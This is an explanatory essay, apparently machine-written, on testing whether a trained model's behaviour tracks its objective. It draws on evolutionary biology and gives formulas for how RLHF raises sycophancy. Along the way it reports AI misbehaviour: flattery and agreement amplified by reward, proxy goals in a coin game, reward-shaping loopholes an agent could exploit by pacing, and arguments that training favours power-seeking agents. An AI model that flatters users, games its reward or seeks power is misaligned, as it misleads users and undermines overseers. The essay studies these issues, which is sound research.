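# Changing the training objective to test whether a learned behavior tracks it

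## What the test asks, and its model in experimental evolution

A program trains on a video game in which a coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learns to run right and collect the coin. This behavior could mean that the program learned to go after coins, or that it learned to go right and collects the coin only because it is there.

Both explanations predict the same moves in these games, so watching more of them can't show which is right. A researcher can change what training rewards, or change the levels, then train again from the same starting point and see whether the behavior changes too. This retraining test is meant to show whether training selected for the behavior or the behavior arose in some other way. Biologists ask the same question about the traits of animals and plants, and they have a well-developed experimental method for answering it. They breed populations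 under different conditions and compare the results.

### Some vocabulary

A neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output by way of a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights. Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, describe the simplest case, supervised learning, in which every input comes with a target output. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs fall from the targets, averaged over the examples. The standard algorithm, gradient descent, then changes the weights θ by

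Δθ = −η ∂L/∂θ

where L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In words: if raising a weight would raise the loss, lower that weight a little. Reinforcement learning has no targets. The network acts, receives a number called a reward, and training pushes it toward actions that bring in the largest total.

The *training objective* is what training pushes a model toward. It depends on the data as much as on the reward or loss. For example, a reward for touching a coin creates one objective when every coin is on the right and a different one when the coins are scattered.

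Chance also affects training. The weights usually start at random values, and the algorithm usually estimates the loss on small random batches of examples. A random seed is the number the computer uses to generate these random choices, and a *replicate run* repeats the same training with a different seed.

Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, using a huge amount of it. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a smaller set of examples, or with a reward, to turn it into something like a helpful assistant. The *starting model* is the model before the training under study, so in a fine-tuning experiment it is usually a pretrained language model. Since nobody can write a formula for a good answer, developers often have people pick the better answer from each of many pairs, then train a second model, called a *preference model*, on those choices.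 Its score serves as the reward.

A behavior *tracks* an objective if it shifts in the predicted direction when someone changes only the objective. A *byproduct* is a behavior that training produced even though the objective did not reward it. A *proxy goal*, such as going right instead of getting the coin, earned the same reward as the intended goal during training but differs from it in other settings.

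### Adaptation or byproduct

In biology, a trait is an adaptation if it exists because it helped the organism's ancestors survive and reproduce. Many traits exist for other reasons. *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) illustrates this with St. Mark's in Venice, whose central dome rests on rounded arches. Where two of the arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. Putting a dome on rounded arches creates these spaces whether or not anyone wants to decorate them. Mosaicists filled each of the four spandrels with an evangelist above and a biblical river below, and the pictures fit so well that a visitor might think the spaces were made for them.

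Gould and Lewontin's biological example was the front legs of *Tyrannosaurus*. A museum label suggested that the legs may have helped the animal get up from lying down. The legs may have done so, but that wouldn't explain why they were so small. Gould and Lewontin thought it more likely that the legs shrank as a side effect of growth in the head and hind limbs.

Their deeper complaint was that adaptive explanations could never be refuted. The biologist Barash had placed a stuffed male bluebird near two nests while the resident male was away, once before there were eggs and twice afterwards. The returning males attacked the dummy and their mates the first time, but much less in the later trials. Barash interpreted this as an evolved defense against cuckoldry, which has no use once the eggs are laid. An obvious alternative is that the males recognized the dummy by the third visit. Showing a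 male the dummy for the first time after the eggs were laid would have tested this, but Barash hadn't done it. Another team repeated the study in a related species, found no such behavior, and proposed a new adaptive explanation that covered both results.

It's easy to reason about AI models in this way. For example, someone might argue that because a chat model flatters its users and users like flattery, training must have rewarded flattery. That may well be true, but it has the same standing as the bluebird story until someone names a result that would count against it.

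### Selection of and selection for

The philosopher Elliott Sober introduced a distinction that sharpens the question and illustrated it with a child's toy. *From Toys to Games* (Luque, 2016) describes the toy as having four platforms, with holes that get narrower from top to bottom. Balls of different sizes and colors start on the highest platform. When the toy is shaken, only the smallest balls, which are also the green ones, reach the bottom. The balls that collect there are all green, but they got there only because they are small.

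According to *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008), there is selection *for* a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. There is selection *of* a trait when the organisms that have it do better on average, whatever the reason. In the toy, there is selection for small size and selection of green balls.

Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini begin the argument of a book by denying that there can be selection for just one of two perfectly correlated traits. Sober (2010) replies to the book in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*. The toy looks like a clear counterexample, and Fodor had already granted in the earlier exchange that it sorts for size and not color. A large green ball would have got stuck. We can't learn this from the balls in the batch, because none is both large and green, but we can learn it from the size of the holes.

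The coin game has the same structure as the toy. Perfect correlation in the training levels makes it hard to tell which property mattered, but there may still be a fact about which one did. Inspecting a neural network is much harder than inspecting the toy's holes, so the researcher changes the data (like adding large green balls to the toy) or the reward (like drilling different holes) and runs the process again.

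Luque objects that the toy represents selection as a filter. Suppose ten birds land on an island with plenty of food, and one pair digests its food twice as fast as the rest. All of them survive and breed, but that pair leaves more descendants. This is selection for fast digestion, even though nothing is filtered out. The distinction between selection of and selection for doesn't depend on filtering, so it can still apply to neural network training, which isn't a filter either.

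### How an evolution experiment works

*Experimental Evolution with Caenorhabditis Nematodes* (Teotónio, Estes and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual design. The experimenter founds several lines from one ancestral population. Some lines go into a new environment, such as a warmer one, while others stay as controls in the environment to which the ancestor had already adapted. Each environment needs more than one line because chance alone will change any single population (genetic drift). Many generations later, the experimenter raises the evolved lines and the ancestor under the same conditions for a while, so that the direct effects of heat or diet wear off, and then measures the trait.

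A line may differ from its ancestor, which biologists call divergence, or from the control lines, called differentiation. Divergence is much easier to detect, but it is weaker evidence because life in a laboratory changes a population whatever the treatment. In simulations with 2, 5 or 15 lines per treatment, Teotónio and colleagues found that one needs a moderate to high number of lines, with large samples from each, to be confident that selection caused the difference. They also warn against statistical models that ignore the random differences between lines. Such models treat fifty worms from one line as fifty separate results, when they are closer to one, and so make the evidence look stronger than it is.

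The first evolution experiment with these worms shows why experiments need controls. Around 1900, Emile Maupas tested whether a population that reproduces only by self-fertilization would die out. His culture collapsed after nearly 50 generations, as the hypothesis predicted, but the cause was a spike in temperature. A control line of worms that mated with males, kept on the same shelf, would have been exposed to the same heat.

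Even a clean experiment runs into the problem of the green balls. A *correlated response* is a change in one trait caused by selection on another, often because the same genes affect both. Tarkington and Zufall (2024), in *Correlated responses to selection across diverse environments during experimental evolution of Tetrahymena*, measured such responses in a single-celled pond organism. For 4,000 generations, they kept four replicate populations of each of three genotypes at 24 °C and another four of each at 37 °C, 24 populations in all. They then measured each population's growth rate at both temperatures and compared it with its ancestor's.

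All the populations had improved at both temperatures. Those that evolved at 24 °C grew 187% faster at 24 °C than their ancestors had, and those that evolved at 37 °C grew 191% faster at 24 °C, although they hadn't lived at that temperature during the experiment. Comparing the two groups shows that a large gain at 24 °C doesn't mean a population evolved there. Someone who had only the warm-evolved populations, and saw that their growth rate at 24 °C had nearly tripled, would naturally guess wrong. Across the whole experiment, the temperature of evolution had no significant overall effect on the size of the gain (p = 0.11), though it did affect how the gain divided between the two test temperatures (p = 0.001). Much of the improvement may have come from conditions all the populations shared, such as the rich broth and the daily transfer to a fresh supply.

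In a second experiment, Tarkington and Zufall grew 13 populations for at least 2,000 generations in media that contained bleach, alcohol, salt and other things that slow growth. In 43 of 124 comparisons, a population's growth rate had risen more in another medium than in its own. But they had almost no replicates within a medium, so they couldn't tell whether a medium tends to have this effect or whether it arose by chance in one population.

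### Programs that copy themselves

Digital organisms are small computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processor time. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used one such system, Avida, in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*. Each population began as 3,600 identical copies of a 50-instruction program that could copy itself but do nothing else useful. A program received processor time faster, and so could copy itself sooner, if it computed any of nine logic functions on numbers it read in. The easiest function doubled the rate, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two 32-bit strings and marks every position at which they agree.

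The experimenters then varied which functions paid, and gave each replicate population its own random seed.

| What the environment paid for | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine functions | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and most simpler functions (one or two unpaid) | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The middle row pools 36 environments with ten populations each, one environment for every way to leave out one or two of the eight simpler functions. Its rate of 34% is not significantly below the 46% of the first row (p = 0.076), and EQU evolved at least once in each of the 36 environments, so no particular simpler function was necessary. But EQU never appeared when all eight were left out. The populations in that last row went through more genotypes on average than those in the first row, about 21.5 million against 12.2 million, so a smaller search doesn't explain their failure.

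This result complicates the retraining test because EQU earned its full reward in every row. Rewarding a behavior wasn't enough to produce it, because selection also needs rewarded intermediate steps. So a behavior's failure to appear under an objective that rewards it doesn't show that rewards for the behavior never matter.

The first row shows why replicates are useful. Of the 50 populations, 27 never reached EQU, although they had the same ancestor and the same rewards as the ones that did. An experimenter who ran only one population in the first environment and one in the last would have had a 54% chance of seeing no EQU in either, and might have concluded that the simpler rewards made no difference.

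Lenski and colleagues could also test whether there was selection *for* EQU, which biologists can rarely do for a trait. In each of the 23 successful populations, they found the mutation that first produced EQU and worked out how it would have affected the program's fitness if EQU had not been rewarded. In 20 cases it would have been harmful, so it's hard to see how those mutations could have been beneficial except through the reward for EQU. In the other three, the mutation would have been beneficial even without the reward.

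Some biologists doubted that experiments on evolving computer programs count as biology. O'Neill (2003), in *Digital Evolution*, quotes the evolutionary biologist Francisco Ayala's objection that computers return only what people put into them, and Lenski's reply that Avida is both an instance of evolution and a model of it. The dispute matters much less for explaining how programs behave than for learning about animals such as dinosaurs.

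### A byproduct that tracks the objective

*The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) raises a different difficulty. Many biological networks are modular, meaning they have tightly connected clusters with few links between them, and biologists disagree about why. The paper describes a simulation in which small networks took eight pixels as input and evolved to detect whether there was an object on both the left and right sides. In one arm, selection favored only correct answers. In another, it also favored fewer and shorter connections. Each arm had 50 trials of 25,000 generations.

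The standard measure of modularity, Q, compares the number of links inside clusters with the number expected by chance. Q was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. The networks handled the left and right inputs in separate modules in 56% of trials with the cost and in none without it. Another arm replaced the cost with a random number and selected for higher values. Its networks were significantly less modular than those with a real cost, so the effect didn't come from just having a second objective. Experiments on language models use a similar control, the *placebo reward*, which carries no information about the right answer.

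No arm of the experiment rewarded modularity directly. Modularity is therefore a byproduct, but it still tracks the objective, increasing when the objective includes a connection cost. This limits what a positive retraining test can establish. If a behavior shifts when the reward changes, then the reward affects the behavior, but it may do so by reinforcing something else that leads to the behavior. To tell whether the effect is direct, the experimenter has to know what the reward measures, or add arms that reward only the behavior or only the other thing.

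Selection can also come to favor a trait that began as a byproduct. When Clune and colleagues moved perfectly performing networks to a related task, those that had evolved with a connection cost adapted in a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for the others. They point out that once there is enough modularity to speed up adaptation, selection could favor it for that reason.

### From populations to models

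Most parts of an evolution experiment have a counterpart in machine learning.

| Evolution experiment | Retraining test |
|---|---|
| Common ancestor | The same starting model for every run |
| Replicate lines | Replicate runs with different random seeds |
| Changed environment | Changed reward, data or fine-tuning target |
| Control lines in the old environment | Runs of equal length under the unchanged objective |
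| Comparison with the ancestor | The starting model's score on the same measure |
| Shared conditions before measurement | The same prompts or game levels for every model |
| Correlated response | A shift in a behavior that the new objective does not pay for |

Neuroscientists already reason this way. Yang and Wang suggest that if networks come to resemble a brain only under certain objectives and constraints, that is a clue to the pressures under which brains evolved.

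The match with Avida is imperfect because mutations there are random and selection keeps the ones that work, whereas gradient descent computes which direction to move each weight to lower the loss. I expect this makes training depend less on luck than evolution does, but it's unclear how much the difference matters.

*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) notes that genetic algorithms learn complex tasks about as well as gradient descent. These algorithms test a whole population of networks and make the next generation by adding random noise to the weights of the best performers. Reinforcement learning is still partly blind, because a model has to try an action before a reward can strengthen it. An agent that never happens to try the rewarded action is in much the same position as the populations that were rewarded only for EQU.

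Another difference is that a training run has no population, only one model whose weights change step by step. "Selection for a behavior" then has to mean that the behavior caused higher reward or lower loss during training, and that the updates strengthened it for that reason, which is still a causal claim of Sober's kind. The statistical lesson about lines also applies, with runs in place of lines. Ten thousand answers from one fine-tuned model can be used to measure that model very precisely, but they provide almost no information about what a different seed would have produced.

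The biggest difference is probably the starting point. The ancestor in Avida could compute no logic functions, so any that appeared later must have evolved during the experiment. A pretrained language model can already flatter, refuse, argue and apologize before fine-tuning, because its training text is full of people doing these things. Fine-tuning may only strengthen or weaken these habits. This is more like the worm experiments that begin with a genetically varied population, where selection can act on existing differences. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the starting model is therefore essential. If the model flattered its users just as much before fine-tuning, there's no sign that fine-tuning produced the flattery. Replicate runs from a single pretrained model also inherit the same habits, so a result they all share could still reflect a quirk of that model.

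### The separating test

It's easy to confuse the retraining test with a *separating test*, which involves no new training. A separating test puts an already trained model in a situation where two candidate goals require different actions. In the coin game, the experimenter moves the coin away from the right-hand end and watches where the agent goes.

The separating test and the retraining test can give different answers about the same behavior. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011) discusses the leopard frog, which shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. Where frogs evolved, enough of those things were flies. To test whether the frog is after flies or dark specks, a separating test would send a pellet past it. The frog snaps at the pellet because its eyes can't tell a pellet from a fly, so this test favors specks. A retraining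 test would evolve the frogs again in a world where dark specks are pellets and flies look like, say, red triangles. Nobody can run that experiment, but philosophers who have used it as a thought experiment expect the new frogs to go for red triangles, so this test favors flies. The two results are compatible because specks trigger the tongue, while the mechanism exists because the specks were flies.

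Goode and Griffiths argued that the thought experiment proves too much. If flies had been bad for frogs, frogs would have evolved to catch whatever was good for them, and by that reasoning every animal's perceptions represent nothing but "fitness-enhancing thing". Artiga thinks that both these critics and their opponents misapply Sober's distinction. Whoever is right about frogs, this kind of reasoning can mislead researchers who study models. If the reward changes, training that works well will tend to produce whatever earns the new reward. The behavior then tracks the reward from one retrained model to the next, but this doesn't show that any of those models has reward as its goal.

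Interpreting the result of a retraining test often requires a separating test. Suppose the coin agent trains again on levels with the coin in random places. It would still run right and take the coin on the old levels, so only a level with the coin somewhere else could show whether the new training had changed anything.

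## What theory predicts when an objective changes

A retraining test needs a prediction to check, and for language models trained on a reward, a formula gives one under idealized conditions. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive it in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* to explain why chat models often become more sycophantic during training, meaning that they agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training against a preference model's score. The formula applies to any behavior, and geneticists have used a closely related one for about fifty years.

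### How a reward reweights the starting model

Take a single prompt, and let p(y) be the probability that the starting model gives the answer y. Each answer has a reward r(y). Training looks for new probabilities q(y) that earn a high average reward without straying too far from p. The usual way to write this is to maximize

E_q[r] − (1/β) KL(q‖p)

where E_q is the average over answers drawn from q. The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over the same answers. It is zero when q and p are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets the *optimization pressure*: the larger it is, the less it costs to move away from the starting model.

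To find the best q, define

q\*(y) = p(y) e^(βr(y)) / Z, with Z = E_p[e^(βr)]

where dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. A little algebra turns the quantity to maximize into (log Z − KL(q‖q\*))/β. Only the divergence depends on q, and it reaches its minimum of zero when q equals q\*. So the ideal trained model is just the starting model with the probability of each answer multiplied by e^(βr) and then rescaled.

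Now let g(y) measure some behavior, for example 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. After training, the average of g is E_p[g e^(βr)]/Z. Subtracting its average before training gives

change in g = (E_p[g e^(βr)] − E_p[g] E_p[e^(βr)]) / Z = Cov_p(g, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and it is positive when they tend to be high together. The right-hand side depends only on the starting model and the reward, so in principle a researcher can calculate the change without training anything. The calculation is the same whether or not anyone meant the reward to encourage the behavior.

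For a behavior that an answer either shows or doesn't, the formula becomes

change in g = p₁p₀(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p₁ is the share of the starting model's answers that show the behavior, p₀ is the share that don't, and m₁ and m₀ are the average values of e^(βr) in the two groups. If the starting model never shows the behavior, p₁ is zero and that share can't change. The same is true if the model always shows it, because then p₀ is zero.

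Training can make a rare behavior more common, but the increase is small unless the reward advantage is large. Training multiplies the odds of the behavior by m₁/m₀. Suppose one answer in 10,000 shows the behavior, and those answers receive a reward of 1 while the rest receive 0. With β = 1, the rate rises to about 2.7 in 10,000. Raising it to half of all answers would take a reward advantage of about 9.2.

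### A worked example

Suppose a user states a false belief. The model either agrees with or corrects the user, in a warm or cold tone. The reward is 1 for a warm answer and 0 for a cold one, whatever the answer's content, and β = 1.

| Answer | Starting model | Weight e^(βr) | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees, warm | 0.30 | 2.72 | 0.48 |
| Agrees, cold | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Corrects, warm | 0.10 | 2.72 | 0.16 |
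| Corrects, cold | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The average weight, Z, is 0.4 × 2.72 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.69. Agreement rises from 0.40 to about 0.54, although the objective doesn't reward it. The covariance formula gives the same answer, since Cov(g, e^(βr)) is 0.241 and dividing by Z gives a change of 0.143.

In this model, agreement rises when warmth is rewarded because warm answers happen to be mostly agreeing ones. Agreement is a byproduct that tracks the objective, like modularity in the simulations by Clune and colleagues. Three quarters of warm answers and one sixth of cold answers agree with the user both before and after training, so training has only made warm answers more common. A researcher who measured only agreement would see it rise when the reward for warmth was introduced, and might wrongly conclude that training had selected for agreement.

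### More pressure, and best-of-N

When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the formula simplifies to

change in g ≈ β Cov_p(g, r)

In the example this gives 0.14, very close to the exact figure. The estimate becomes less accurate as the pressure rises. At β = 3 it gives 0.82 for agreement, but the exact value is 0.71. Agreement can never exceed 0.75, however strong the pressure, because only 75% of warm answers agree.

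Stronger pressure can reverse the direction of the change. Shapira and colleagues note that as β grows, e^(βr) gives more weight to the highest rewards. Suppose half of a model's answers are flattering. Plain answers always get a reward of 1, while 90% of flattering answers get 0 and the other 10% get 5. Flattery gets a lower average reward (0.5 against 1), and at β = 0.1 its share falls slightly, to 49%. At β = 1 the rare rewards of 5 dominate, and its share rises to 85%. A behavior could therefore change in one direction in an experiment at low pressure and in the opposite direction in a model that a company trains much harder.

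The covariance formula has a counterpart for *best-of-N sampling*, which involves no change to the model's weights. The model gives N answers to a prompt, and the system keeps the one the preference model scores highest. Let U(y) be the probability that a fresh answer from the starting model scores no higher than y. An answer wins if the other N − 1 all score no higher, which happens with probability U(y)^(N−1). Any of the N draws could be the winner, so

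change in g = N Cov_p(g, U^(N−1))

The proof assumes there are no ties. The example has many, because every warm answer earns 1, but breaking them at random solves the problem. With N = 2, the chance of at least one warm answer is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, and agreement is 0.64 × 3/4 + 0.36 × 1/6 = 0.54. So picking the better of two answers has almost the same effect here as training with β = 1. With N = 4, agreement reaches 0.67.

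The best-of-N formula is exact, but the one for training is idealized. Shapira and colleagues assume that training finds the best possible probabilities, whereas a real network has limited capacity and its developers stop training it at some point. The formula also treats each prompt separately, but in a real network the same weights produce the answers to every prompt, so training on one prompt can change the answer to another. This omission matters a lot for proxy goals, because they show up in situations that training didn't include.

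For chat models, changing the objective often means changing the human comparisons used to train the preference model. The usual Bradley–Terry model of these comparisons assumes that the log-odds that people prefer one answer to another equal the difference between the answers' rewards. Shapira and colleagues show that, under this assumption, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds that people prefer the agreeing answer, across pairs with one of each. They also measured such gaps in public preference models, which often gave agreeing answers higher rewards.

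Which kind of answer the reward favors depends on how strongly raters prefer it in each pair, not just on how often it wins. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine tenths of these pairs, but only 1% of the time in the rest, perhaps because agreeing there would be dangerous. The average log-odds are −0.28, so the reward favors correction even though raters usually prefer agreement in most pairs. If a researcher removed the dangerous pairs from the data, the average would become positive and the reward would favor agreement.

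### The same covariance in genetics

The equation that geneticists use is due to George Price, and Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it from definitions alone. Each parent makes up some share of a population and has a trait value z. Its fitness w is the factor by which its lineage's share grows, so w averages 1 over the population. Its offspring have the trait value z + Δz. The average among the offspring is then E(w(z + Δz)), and subtracting the average among the parents leaves

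change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

The covariance is the part of the change due to selection. The other term, transmission, covers ways in which offspring differ from their parents.

To apply this to a language model, we can treat each possible answer as a parent, its probability as its share, and e^(βr)/Z as its fitness. Reweighting changes how often the model gives an answer but not the answer itself, so Δz is zero, leaving the formula for the ideal trained model.

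Critics have dismissed Price's equation as a truism. Gardner accepts that it predicts nothing by itself, because it only divides a change into parts, but defends it as a general definition of selection. The language model formula does make predictions, because it calculates fitness from a known reward rather than from which answers became more common.

Alan Robertson, who worked on animal breeding, reached a similar result at about the same time. His rule is that the change selection passes on to the next generation equals the *genetic* covariance between the trait and fitness. *The ‘algebra of evolution’* (Hajduk, Walling and colleagues, 2020) shows why the word "genetic" matters. The study followed 3,808 nestlings of the superb fairy-wren, a small Australian bird, over 26 breeding seasons. About 40% of the young died in the four weeks after leaving the nest. Heavier nestlings were more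 likely to survive, with a standardized slope of survival on weight of 0.108 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.187).

Hajduk and colleagues used the birds' family tree to isolate inherited differences in weight and found a slope of −0.025, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.107. There was therefore no sign that genes for higher nestling weight improved survival. Weight and survival rose and fell together within and between years, which suggests that good conditions improved both.

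Differences between prompts can create the same misleading correlation. Suppose a model agrees more often on easy questions, where the user is usually right and the preference model gives nearly every answer a high score. Agreement and reward are then correlated across prompts. But training changes the model's answers, not the prompts people send, so in the ideal case this correlation has no effect on behavior. Predicting the effect of training requires calculating the covariance between agreement and reward within each prompt, then averaging over prompts.

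Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends Price's bookkeeping to gradient descent by writing each update as

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The force f is typically the slope of performance with respect to each weight, and the matrix M rescales it. In a biological population, M is the covariance matrix of the traits. In plain gradient descent, M scales all directions equally. The term b includes momentum from earlier steps and any built-in pull toward particular weights, and ξ is random noise. The equation again divides up a change rather than predicting it, but it does show that factors other than the reward move a model. For example, a pull toward small weights acts under any reward, so models trained on different rewards may share a behavior that none of the rewards favored.

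### Direct and indirect selection

In the worked example, agreement covaries with reward only because warmth does. Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, gave biologists a method for distinguishing such cases from direct selection on a trait. Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, describes the method as partly a response to Gould and Lewontin, to whom Lande and Arnold replied that selection can be measured.

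Their method is multiple regression. One records several traits for each individual along with its fitness, then estimates how fitness depends on each trait when the others are held constant. The slope for a trait, its selection gradient, measures direct selection. (Biologists write it β, but to avoid confusion with optimization pressure it will be d here.) The total change that selection causes in trait i is then

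s_i = d₁P_i1 + d₂P_i2 + … + d_nP_in

where P_ij is the covariance of traits i and j. The term with P_ii, the trait's own variance, is the direct part. All the others are indirect.

Holsinger (2017), in *Selection on multiple characters*, works through one of Lande and Arnold's data sets, which covers 94 bugs, 39 alive and 55 dead, collected on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm. The survivors' thoraxes were smaller on average by 0.06 standard deviations. But the gradient for thorax size was strongly positive, at 0.58, so a larger thorax helped a bug that was otherwise the same. Selection strongly favored small wings (a gradient of −0.74), and wing size had a correlation of 0.71 with thorax size. Selection on wings therefore contributed about −0.53 to the change in thorax size, almost enough to cancel the direct effect, and the other two traits in the analysis made the total slightly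 negative.

The same calculation works for the four kinds of answer. Agreement and warmth each have a variance of 0.24, and their covariance is 0.14. Regressing the relative weight e^(βr)/Z on both gives a gradient of 0 for agreement and 1.02 for warmth. The change in agreement is therefore 0 × 0.24 + 1.02 × 0.14 = 0.143. All of this change is indirect and comes from agreement's covariance with warmth. If the starting model's tone had been unrelated to whether it agreed, the covariance would have been zero and agreement would have stayed at 0.40. A researcher can test this explanation by building such a starting model and training it on the same reward.

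Direct and indirect selection can also cancel in a language model. Shapira and colleagues show that the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it is (1/β) log(m₁/m₀), which is 0.58 in the example. With that penalty, agreement stays at exactly 0.40 while warmth rises from 0.40 to 0.57. The objective's effect on agreement is again visible in the proportions, because the share of agreement among warm answers drops from 75% to 63%. Someone who saw only the overall rate of agreement might think the objective had no effect on it.

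Breeding experiments that change selection on one trait can also change selection on a correlated trait. *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size II. Quantitative genetics* describes fish bred for large size in one line and small size in another, alongside a control line. The experimenters applied the same maturity rule to every line, breeding only from mature fish. But because size and maturity were correlated, the selection gradient on maturity was about 2.4 in the small line, 1.1 in the control line and −1.7 in the large line. Body size responded in only one of the two directions, so reversing an objective doesn't always reverse its effect.

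Regression can't separate the effects of two traits that always occur together in the data, which is also the problem with the original coin levels. Suppose the starting model gives only two kinds of answer, warm agreement (probability 0.4) and cold correction (0.6). A reward for warmth and a reward for agreement assign the same number to every answer the model gives, so they produce the same trained model, with both traits at 0.64. The regression can estimate the sum of the two gradients but not each one's share. More samples or replicate runs won't help. The researcher needs new data in which the traits occur separately, such as examples of cold agreement.

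Unmeasured traits can also make indirect selection look direct. Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) note that Robertson's covariance can't distinguish direct from indirect selection, while selection gradients can, but only among the traits in the analysis. If the researcher in the example had recorded agreement and length but not warmth, agreement might have had a positive gradient and looked like a target of selection. Language model answers differ in more ways than a researcher can measure, so an apparent direct effect is always relative to the traits included in the analysis.

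### Reward changes that leave the best behavior alone

In theory, some changes to a reward shouldn't change behavior at all. The simplest is adding the same constant to the reward of every answer. This multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which cancels when dividing by Z. Multiplying the reward by a positive number does have an effect. For example, doubling r is the same as halving β, so the best answer stays the best, but the model moves further toward it.

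A placebo reward should also have no effect on the ideal model. If a coin toss decides the reward, every kind of answer gets the same reward on average, so the covariance is zero for every behavior. A shift that appears across many replicate runs with such a reward must have another cause, such as the training algorithm.

In tasks with many steps, developers often add small rewards along the way because the final reward comes too late to guide learning. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to do this without changing which behavior is best. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, set out the method for agents whose choices can depend on everything that has happened so far. Choose any bounded function Φ, called a potential, that gives a number to each situation and is zero once the episode is over. Then replace the reward at each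 step with

r′ = r + γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. When one adds up the steps, each potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus and cancels, except for the one at the start. Every course of action from a given situation gains or loses the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change.

For example, suppose a coin is ten squares to the agent's right, there is no discounting, and the potential Φ is minus the distance to the coin. The agent gains 1 for each step to the right and loses 1 for each step to the left. If it reaches the coin, it collects 10 in bonuses plus the value of the coin. If it runs out of time six squares short, it has collected 4, and it gets another 6 because the potential must return to zero at the end. The bonuses total 10 in both cases, so the total rewards differ only by the value of the coin. If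 the designer had rewarded steps to the right without penalizing steps to the left, the agent could have collected more by pacing back and forth.

Wu and colleagues also give a general condition for when intermediate rewards are safe, meaning that every policy that is optimal for them is also optimal for the final outcome. This holds if and only if, in every situation, all the actions that lead to the highest total of intermediate rewards, assuming the best possible play afterwards, also lead to the best final outcome. Only the ranking of the totals matters, so the rewards for individual steps don't have to match particular values. If an action that leads to a worse outcome ties for the highest total, the condition fails, because the agent may choose that action.

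Small errors in the intermediate rewards provably leave the best action ranked first if its value exceeds the next best by a large enough margin. Suppose the best action is worth 10 and the next best 8. If the intermediate rewards misstate each value by less than 1, the best action still comes to more than 9 and the other to less than 9. In the accompanying experiments, agents that choose which tools to use changed their choices roughly where this condition predicted.

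A researcher can check the condition before running a retraining test. If the old and new objectives have the same best action everywhere, we learn very little from an unchanged behavior about whether the reward shaped it. But the condition concerns only the best behavior, and training may stop well short of it. In the covariance formula, a new reward that keeps the ranking of answers but widens the gaps between them still makes the top answers more common. So a model may do something more or less often even when the best action stays the same.

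### Behavior that is useful for most goals

A behavior can also stay the same under objectives that really differ, if it helps with all of them. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with Pac-Man. Suppose the player can be killed by a nearby ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple, and these outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Of the six possible orders, two make death the best outcome and four make it best to stay alive. A player who always goes for the best outcome will avoid the ghost under four of the six goals, only because more of the outcomes involve staying alive.

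Their theorem doesn't require the player to be optimal. A decision procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if changing its settings can switch its choice from A to B. Suppose that for every setting that leads to A, the values can be shuffled in n ways that lead to B instead, and that no two of these shuffles ever produce the same setting. Then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A, because each A setting comes with n B settings of its own. In Pac-Man, n is 2.

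The paper's title refers to power because staying alive, or reaching a position with many options, is useful for many goals. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that advanced training methods will tend to produce agents that seek power over people, but their theorem is only about the share of shuffled settings that favor a behavior. Developers don't choose rewards by shuffling values at random, so that share isn't the probability that a real system will show the behavior.

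This result implies that retraining an agent on arbitrarily chosen objectives can be misleading. Suppose 99 out of 100 possible goals favor staying alive, and a researcher retrains an agent on five goals picked at random. There is about a 95% chance that all five favor staying alive. The behavior would then look independent of the reward, even though each reward had reinforced it. A better test includes a goal for which the behavior is useless or counterproductive. In Montezuma's Revenge, a difficult adventure game, most goals based on the final screen favor leaving the first room, since many more screens are possible outside it. But if the agent is rewarded only for being at the starting position, any reasonable algorithm will learn to stay there.

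Montezuma's Revenge also shows how a lack of exploration can make an agent insensitive to its reward. DQN, an early algorithm for training neural networks to play Atari games, never learned to leave the first room. Turner and Tadepalli observe that rewarding items in other rooms could not have changed this. A stronger algorithm might respond to the same change in reward. They add that under a constant reward, an agent would stay in the first room because of inductive bias, the tendencies that come from the network and the training algorithm. Three agents could therefore all stay in the room for different reasons: one because staying earns more reward, one because it never found the door, and one because its reward is the same whether it stays or leaves.

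### Rival explanations for a result

When researchers change the objective by changing the data, the behavior may also change for another reason. Scattering the coins changes the objective, but it also shows the network coins in many different places, which may make it easier to learn what a coin looks like. An agent may then go after coins because the objective changed or because it can now recognize them. To separate the two explanations, researchers can keep the scattered levels and train one set of agents to reach the coin and another to reach the right-hand end.

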